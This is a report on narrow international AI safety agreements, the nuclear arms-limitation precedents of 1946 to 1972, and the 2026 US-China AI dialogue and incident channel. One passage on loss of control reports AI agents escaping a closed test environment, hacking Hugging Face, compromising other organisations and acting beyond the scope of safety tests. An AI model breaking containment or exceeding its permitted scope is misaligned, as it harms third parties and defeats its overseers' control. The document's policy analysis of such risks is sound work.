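# Narrow international agreements on AI safety: shared tests, joint monitoring and scientist exchanges

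## What a narrow agreement contains and how it differs from a full treaty

A narrow AI safety agreement between states covers a few specified safety measures and leaves most AI development unrestricted. Governments that join one might test AI models together, observe some of the facilities where companies train them, exchange scientists, or warn each other when a system causes serious harm. A full treaty would be binding, limit AI development itself, and provide for inspection and enforcement. No group of states has concluded one. Interest in the narrow kind grew during 2026, when the United States and China ended a two-year break in official talks on AI risk and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

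The systems that concern governments here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, so it is hard to predict from its intended use what harm it could do. Developers and governments therefore rely on safety tests, also called evaluations, which are structured trials to find dangerous abilities or behaviour. A test might measure whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. However, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that a change in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and that testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The British government's testing body does not offer its results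 as proof that a system is safe.

### Three questions to ask of any agreement

An agreement can be called "limited" or "modest" because it covers little, because it isn't legally binding, or because it provides only for sharing information and doesn't limit what the parties may do. These properties can vary independently, as three examples show.

A narrow agreement might be a promise to exchange testing methods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a promise covers one activity. Either government can stop without breaking any law, and neither gives up anything it wants to build.

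The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was also narrow. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal. Yet it was legally binding and restricted what its parties could do.

A treaty that caps AI training differs from both. Most drafts define the cap by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Drafters use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the chips that supply it are physical goods from a small number of producers, which makes them easier to count than algorithms or data. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but it imposes extra duties above that threshold rather than a ban. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues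 review would forbid training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any such threshold becomes outdated quickly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

| Example | How much it covers | Binding in law | Information or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to exchange testing methods | One activity | No | Information |
| 1963 ban on nuclear tests outside underground sites | One class of weapons test | Yes | Conduct |
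| Treaty that caps AI training | All training above the cap, in every member state | Yes | Conduct |

"Narrow" describes only the first column. A narrow agreement can be binding and can restrict what states do, as long as it leaves most AI development alone.

Much of the present disagreement about US-China talks concerns the last column. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should only share information, at least until they trust each other better. They reject a proposal by the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire for modest constraints on both countries' AI. They consider even agreed "red lines" on AI-enabled cyber operations, an idea of the analyst Paul Triolo, too ambitious for the next phase. In their scheme, the governments would act in parallel, each adopting safety practices because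 it sees their value and not in exchange for concessions. Neither would need to check what the other was doing, because neither's restraint would depend on the other's. However, parallel action cannot produce measures that a government would accept only if its rival accepted them too, and these probably include limits on development.

Some understandings go beyond sharing information and address conduct, but set no binding limits. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Bessent described a similar understanding about major military operations, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the 2024 announcement, because each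 already had its own reasons for the policy.

Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for a usually voluntary step, such as notification, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces or technology. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) puts the US-China dialogue and incident channel in this category because they have no enforcement and no verification, the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. States can drop such measures easily. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, called for. Even then the measure had some value, because a state that departs from an established practice gives its rivals an early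 warning.

### The four components

Most measures proposed for narrow agreements fall into four groups: shared tests, monitoring, scientist exchanges and incident alerts. Shared tests give a government a second set of results to check its own against, and sometimes access to models it could not otherwise examine. Monitoring is the ongoing observation of chips, training runs or models, and it lets a government learn about work abroad before a finished model appears. Scientist exchanges give it people who have seen how the other side's researchers work and can tell a difference in method from an evasion. Incident alerts give it the other side's account of an event while it is still deciding whether the event was an accident or an attack.

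Some of these components are easier to agree on than others. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article from September 2026, treats incident communication as the most feasible, followed by common testing methods. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a sweeping framework unrealistic in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese views from May 2026. She recommends technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her list omits monitoring, perhaps because it requires a state to let a rival observe work in progress.

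An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Incident reporting is the most feasible component of a narrow agreement, but Washington and Beijing have published no definition of an incident that both are known to accept, so each government would decide for itself which events it had to report.

AI safety institutes are the natural bodies to run shared tests. The term here covers any government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Scholefield and colleagues list such bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. An international network of them began work in November 2024, without China.

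How much access a tester needs from a developer depends on how the model is released. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can run and test it. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese developers release almost all their models in this form, whereas the strongest American models stay on their owners' servers. An American institute can therefore test most Chinese models without asking anyone, while a Chinese institute needs a company's permission to test the strongest American ones. But users can also modify a downloaded model and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge, and no government or company can recall the copies. An agreement under which developers control who uses a dangerous model would do little about a model that is already public.

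### The risks that rivals share

Rival states have reason to cooperate on a risk that threatens both of them and that neither can remove alone. Three risks recur in the proposals: cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision.

The case for cooperation on cyberattack became more concrete in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public and announced that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. The Indian Express observes that Washington and Beijing would both presumably value such a system for their own operations, but that neither wants it to spread to malicious actors. The two governments therefore share an interest in denying this ability to third parties, but not in abolishing it. An agreement on that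 basis would cover less than one to give up the ability, and it would not restrict what the two governments might do to each other.

Governments also share an interest in preventing biological weapons, since an epidemic would not stop at a border, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite an objection to current tests from the researcher Luca Righetti, that a model can answer biology questions correctly without necessarily being able to help an untrained person make a weapon. Two governments could therefore see the same test result and disagree about whether it shows a danger.

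Loss of control became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how a group of OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Because the incidents involved both American and Chinese models, neither government can easily dismiss the problem as the other's propaganda.

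The implications of the incidents are less clear. The Indian Express attributes them to poorly designed testing environments that let increasingly capable agents do things they were not supposed to do. If that explanation is sufficient, exchanging better designs would address much of the danger, and a narrow agreement might be enough. If agents are becoming too capable for any environment engineers can build, better designs would only delay the danger, and the case for limits on development becomes stronger. In either case, a government whose networks are attacked by a foreign AI agent has to judge quickly whether the attack was intended. Xiao warns that a state could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, and this danger is greatest between rivals.

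### The parties

The United States and China matter most because their companies lead the field and because each country's progress makes the other less willing to slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models trail American ones by months on general benchmarks. With so small a gap, a dangerous ability in an American model may soon appear in a Chinese one. The gap also limits how much the United States can slow down. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. An agreement that left out either country would not solve this problem.

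Chinese experts evidently disagree about whether China and the United States should act alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, contends that only these two countries have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai objects to a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports both positions.

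Allied states are the most obvious additional parties, since several already have safety institutes that work together. The United Nations has many more members, but China and the United States view it differently. China backs two UN initiatives on AI and has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). President Donald Trump rejected calls for international cooperation on AI in his 2026 address to the General Assembly.

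Companies cannot sign a treaty between states, but they own the models and hold most of the information that an agreement would need. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew the safeguarded model from the public until the government relented. To keep a promise to share a model, Washington would thus need the owner's cooperation or a legal way to compel it. Beijing would have similar difficulty getting information from its companies. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by The Korea Times.

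Who attends a meeting also affects what it can achieve. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between private experts Track 2, and talks that include both Track 1.5. Private experts can explore an idea that their governments are not ready to endorse, but only officials can commit a state. The US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 was Track 1, but MacCarthy and Schonander say it still went badly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

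### Useful in themselves, or as a step?

Supporters of narrow agreements make two claims for them. One is that the measures reduce danger directly, for instance by stopping an accident from turning into a military crisis. The other is that they prepare the way for broader cooperation. The German Marshall Fund article suggests that talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination in later years. Either claim could be true without the other. A reliable incident channel might prevent a war even if it never leads to a treaty, and a scientific exchange with no immediate value might train the people who later negotiate one.

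The goals may also conflict, because a government that can point to a working dialogue may feel less pressure to accept limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Leaders can also announce cooperation well before agreeing on its substance. Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

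Many of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review regard voluntary commitments as insufficient for the risks of advanced AI. The obvious alternative, a full treaty, has poor prospects at present. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that rebuilding the treaty-based management of nuclear risk is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". It also reports that concern about AI has led to some modest progress outside traditional arms control. A narrow agreement may therefore be the only kind available for some time. It is worth having if its measures are useful in themselves or as a step to something larger.

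## How nuclear arms limitation began, 1946 to 1972

The early nuclear period is the closest precedent for narrow agreements on AI. The United States first proposed to put every dangerous use of atomic energy under an international authority. After that plan failed, the nuclear powers did not seriously pursue smaller measures for almost a decade. The main ones date from 1959 to 1972, and none required either superpower to destroy any warheads.

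### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all activities that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Most of the design came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to *Negotiating International Control*, an official Department of Energy history, their design relied more on ownership than on inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by anyone else would be a clear sign of a violation. Baruch added that violators would be sure to be punished and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

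The main dispute was whether control or disarmament should come first. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only once an adequate system of control was working effectively. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and adding measures to ensure compliance afterwards. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (Papers Past), his draft convention gave states three months to destroy their stocks and six months to legislate penalties. He also refused to give up the veto.

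Either plan would have left one side exposed for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Baruch proposed moving in stages, which could have spread out the risk but not removed it.

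The Soviet position on inspection shifted slightly. In November 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal, according to documents from Stalin's files discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. However, these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

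A better sequence would probably not have saved the 1946 plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin expected the same of President Truman. The United States never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. It was demobilising its army and, according to the Department of Energy history, would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops threatened Europe. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that comprehensive plans fail because they are comprehensive, since two governments that wanted the bomb might have rejected a modest plan as well.

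### The turn to partial measures

By 1955 a complete ban was harder to verify than in 1946, because both superpowers had been producing nuclear material for years and inspectors could not establish how much a government had already hidden. The Soviet Union conceded this in its disarmament proposals of May 10, 1955. Premier Nikolai Bulganin explained the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US arms control agency, interprets the concession as the end of Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection.

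The May proposals also included a ban on nuclear tests. In March 1956 Moscow went further and listed three measures that states could take without waiting for general disarmament: an end to thermonuclear tests, no atomic weapons for troops in Germany, and cuts of up to 15 per cent in military budgets. Washington was moving in the same direction. In April 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that the two sides would agree in his lifetime on further cuts in the overall size of forces, and he hoped that negotiators would not tie easier problems to that one (U.S. Department of State, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957*, 1957). A US Information Service article in The Press (1957) suggested that a limited first step might in time lead to a comprehensive arrangement.

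Nuclear tests were an obvious candidate for a partial measure because fallout harmed people far from the test site. In March 1954 an American thermonuclear device at Bikini atoll exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. The American and Soviet governments both had an interest in stopping the fallout, whatever they thought of each other's weapons.

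Even so, each side tied the test ban to other demands when that suited it. The Western powers insisted on progress in other areas of arms control, particularly an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, until the United States and Britain dropped the condition in January 1959. In June 1961 Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev linked the ban to general and complete disarmament, and he kept that condition until November.

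Some partial measures also failed. In 1957 the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states, with inspection from the ground and the air. The United States rejected the plan the next year, partly because it would have accepted the division of Germany. A conference on preventing surprise attack met for five weeks at the end of 1958 and agreed on nothing. The Soviet delegates wanted observation posts combined with troop reductions in Central Europe, while the Western delegates wanted to inspect missiles and bombers. These proposals covered much less than disarmament, but they affected the military balance in Germany, where neither side would compromise. The partial measures that succeeded mostly dealt with matters of less immediate military importance.

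| Agreement | What it limited | What it left out | How states checked it | Time to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958–61 | All American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | Weapons production; French tests | Each state's own instruments | No agreed text; parallel declarations |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | The rest of the world | Inspection of any station at any time | About a year and a half |
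| Hot Line Agreement, 1963 | Nothing; it set up a communications link | All weapons | Regular use of the line | About six months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests; weapons production | Each state's own instruments | Eight years, the last text in ten days |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit; bases on the Moon | Missiles that pass through space; spy satellites | Visits to stations on the Moon; own tracking in orbit | About six months |
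| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The size of existing arsenals | International inspection of declared materials | About three years |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Nothing; it required warnings | All weapons | No procedure | Under two years |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads and bombers | Satellites and other national means | Two and a half years |
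| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Defences against aircraft | Satellites and other national means | Two and a half years |

### Antarctica and the testing moratorium

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and, under Article V, nuclear explosions on the continent. Article VII allows the main parties to send observers to any station at any time and to inspect from the air. The Soviet Union refused such free access at home but accepted it in Antarctica because observers would find research stations there, not missile sites. Seven countries had territorial claims in Antarctica, and the treaty suspended the dispute over these claims without resolving it.

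The testing moratorium covered far more but lasted only three years. In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of negotiations, and the Soviet Union stopped too after a last series of tests in early November. The three governments never agreed on common terms. President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing again. The Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no commitment to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

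At the April 1957 meeting, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted that scientists would drift away from the American weapons laboratories during a pause in testing and that resuming would be difficult. He also thought the Soviet Union could break the agreement and end up far ahead. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. Strauss was right that the Soviet Union might break the pause, but wrong about how hard it would be to resume, because the United States was testing again within two weeks. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

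The moratorium stopped tests underground as well as in the air, whereas the treaty of 1963 would still allow underground tests. But each government had attached its own conditions to the moratorium and could decide for itself when they no longer held.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators had meanwhile spent years working on a permanent ban on all tests. Their main difficulty was identifying underground tests. Explosions and earthquakes both send waves through rock, and seismographs of the time could not always tell them apart. In 1958, experts from East and West had proposed a network of 170 to 180 land stations, but data from American underground tests then showed that their methods worked less well than they had believed. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

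The Soviet Union would allow no more than three such inspections a year on its territory. The United States and Britain wanted the number to depend on how many events their instruments could not identify. The United States asked for 20 in 1960 and came down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev believed, or claimed to believe, that he had already met the American terms. He wrote to President John F. Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator had described two to four inspections as enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten.

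*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI limits, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific results. More visits would have given Washington more assurance and, in Moscow's view, more opportunities to spy. Agreeing on five visits would not have been enough to produce a treaty. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect, the nationality of the inspectors and the criteria for choosing an event to inspect, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, an official history with the treaty text.

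The solution was to exclude underground tests from the ban. In 1959 Eisenhower had suggested starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and in 1962 the Soviet Union had rejected an Anglo-American offer of a partial ban. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban. Delegations from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on July 15 and initialled a text ten days later. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force in October.

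Instruments outside Soviet territory could detect violations of this ban. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that winds carry across borders, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting such debris. Explosions in the air and under water also produce pressure waves that travel far. Diplomats later called such methods "national technical means", a term that covers the satellites, sensors and other instruments a state uses to watch another state without entering its territory. The treaty has no article on inspection. Bulganin had argued in 1956 that no nuclear explosion could escape detection abroad, and the treaty applied only to the environments where both governments thought this was close enough to the truth.

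One rule, which allows an underground test only if no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory, proved awkward to apply. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that American and Soviet underground tests sometimes vented gases and particles across borders after 1963. Both governments could detect these possible breaches but preferred not to dispute them publicly.

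### What the test ban changed

The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground without making them less frequent. The counts below come from the US Department of Energy's official list of American tests and the Russian government's 1996 catalogue of Soviet ones. They leave out 24 tests that the United States conducted jointly with Britain.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, in space or under water, all before the treaty | 215 | 219 |
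| Underground, up to the end of 1962 | about 85 | 2 |
| Underground, from 1963 | about 730 | 494 |
| Total | 1,030 | 715 |

The United States averaged about 17 tests a year from 1945 to 1962 and about 24 a year from 1963 until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet average rose slightly, from about 16 to about 18. Continued testing was partly a condition of American support for the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that they could accept the treaty if the government kept up a vigorous underground programme and maintained its laboratories. Strauss's fear that the scientists would leave therefore did not come true.

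The treaty did little to limit weapons development, but it did much more for public health because the two countries responsible for most of the fallout stopped producing it in large amounts. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty now has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty commits the original parties to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time". When other members tried to extend the ban to underground tests at a conference in 1991, the United States made clear that it would block the change. It could do so because every amendment needs the consent of all three original parties.

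### Warnings, space and the spread of weapons

Two of the agreements dealt only with communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The United States proposed a direct link that December and signed the Hot Line Agreement with the Soviet Union in June 1963. The line consisted of teleprinters connected by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. The two countries' leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, to explain the movements of their fleets.

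In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, each superpower promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these created a risk of war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement is the nearest nuclear equivalent to the AI incident channel that the United States and China are discussing. Defining which events to report was easier in 1971, because both sides knew what a nuclear detonation was.

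Like the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty prohibited something neither superpower was doing. Its parties may not place nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Ballistic missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets, remained legal, as did reconnaissance satellites. Governments agreed on the text in only about six months in 1966, three years after a UN resolution had called on them not to put such weapons in orbit.

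The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer to negotiate and imposed more obligations, mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials had identified their common interest by 1957, when they discussed the "fourth country" problem, the prospect that states beyond the three nuclear powers would build bombs. Harold Stassen, who led the American delegation in London, suggested that states without nuclear weapons might renounce them if the nuclear powers stopped producing material for weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Under the 1968 treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, with no deadline.

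In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside it, and inspectors examined only what members declared. He gives much of the credit for the small number of nuclear states to other causes, including American and Soviet pressure on allies and security guarantees that made having their own bomb less attractive. Export controls and stronger inspections came later, in response to India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

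### SALT I: launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969 and were the first to set limits on the superpowers' main nuclear forces. They produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites for defence against long-range missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Both governments had come to think that a large defence would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

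The Interim Agreement limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired, and counted each one once, whatever its missile carried. By American figures, the freeze left the United States with 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The ceilings for submarine launchers were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, which each side could reach only by retiring older launchers. The United States accepted lower numbers because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and was ahead in fitting multiple warheads to a single missile.

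A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads that can strike separate targets. The negotiators considered banning MIRVs in 1970 but could not agree on terms. The United States wanted to prohibit testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such a system, rejected inspection and wanted to prohibit production but not tests. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were inside it. The two governments therefore limited what they could count from space, and the military competition shifted to things they could not count that way, such as the number of warheads on each missile.

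In early 1970, the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles with one warhead each. By the end of the decade, 550 of the 1,054 missiles carried three warheads each and the rest still carried one, which raised the total to 2,154 warheads without any new silos. The United States had also replaced 496 of its 656 submarine missiles with a type that usually carried about ten warheads, so those 496 missiles carried roughly 5,000 warheads altogether.

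The Soviet Union started deploying MIRVs later than the United States but put more of them on land-based missiles. According to data the two governments exchanged in June 1979, it had reduced its land-based launchers to 1,398, but 608 of these were for MIRVed missiles, of types that carried four to ten warheads each. By September 1990, long after the Interim Agreement had expired, the same number of launchers held missiles with 6,612 warheads.

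SALT I only partly explains this growth. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, two years before the agreement, and had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that justification, yet deployment continued. But the freeze on launchers made adding warheads the most convenient way to expand an arsenal.

MIRVs also made a further limit on testing easier to accept. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, explains that the need for tests of extremely high yield fell sharply once missiles carried several smaller warheads. The superpowers then agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below a fixed yield, a limit that by then required them to give up little.

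### The effects of the Cuban crisis and of satellites

The Hot Line and the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and popular accounts often credit the crisis with both. The claim is strongest for the Hot Line, which addressed a problem the crisis had exposed. Clemens and Griffiths trace the leaders' habit of writing to each other directly back to the mid-1950s, but neither government had made a dedicated line a priority before October 1962.

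The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than its content. The Nuclear Museum names both the crisis and public fear of fallout as causes, and the public had feared fallout since 1954. The terms of a partial ban had already been proposed by 1962, when Khrushchev's government refused them, but he accepted them in July 1963. The crisis had frightened him, but he had also completed two large series of atmospheric tests since September 1961, and his quarrel with China gave him reason to seek better relations with the West. The evidence does not show clearly how much each of these motives mattered.

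Satellites had little to do with the test ban, since the first American satellites built to detect nuclear explosions were launched in October 1963, after the treaty had entered into force. But SALT would hardly have been possible without satellites. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from orbit since 1960, and by 1972 both sides could count each other's silos and submarines without on-site inspections. Much of the reassurance people associate with SALT came from these photographs, which the two governments would have taken anyway.

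In both SALT agreements, each side undertook not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its forces from them. The ABM Treaty also limited missile defences to a small fraction of what either country could have built. It is less clear that the launcher freeze changed what the United States built, because Washington had already stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967 for its own reasons. The Soviet Union was still building when the talks began, so the freeze may have kept its force smaller than it would otherwise have been, though no one can say by how much.

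## The US-China dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents are the closest precedents for what the United States and China are trying to set up for AI. By early December 2026, the two governments had held only one official meeting devoted to AI risk, though they had made announcements about AI after five summits. They had also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November.

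### From Geneva to Miami

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold formal government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats.

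The contrast is less sharp in other accounts. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and neither body tests AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, finds that both governments relied on generalists with no technical capacity to assess frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, but that the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator also took part.

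The delegations probably differed more in purpose than in expertise. Geopolitechs reports that Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. A Chinese delegation with that aim had good reason to raise politics and trade, and the discussion drifted to both.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office. More than two years passed without an official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

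Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos could do. Just before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued for talks, reasoning that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and pose similar risks. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society notes that Washington issued no matching statement. Bessent did speak of a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

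Trade negotiators then took over the subject from diplomats. An analysis from Fudan University attributes the change to the regular contact the trade teams already had. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

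Beijing accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in a legal text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems that far surpass people, so a literal reading of "SI incidents" would exclude most of the incidents the channel is meant to cover.

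The presidents also described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI development must always stay under human control.

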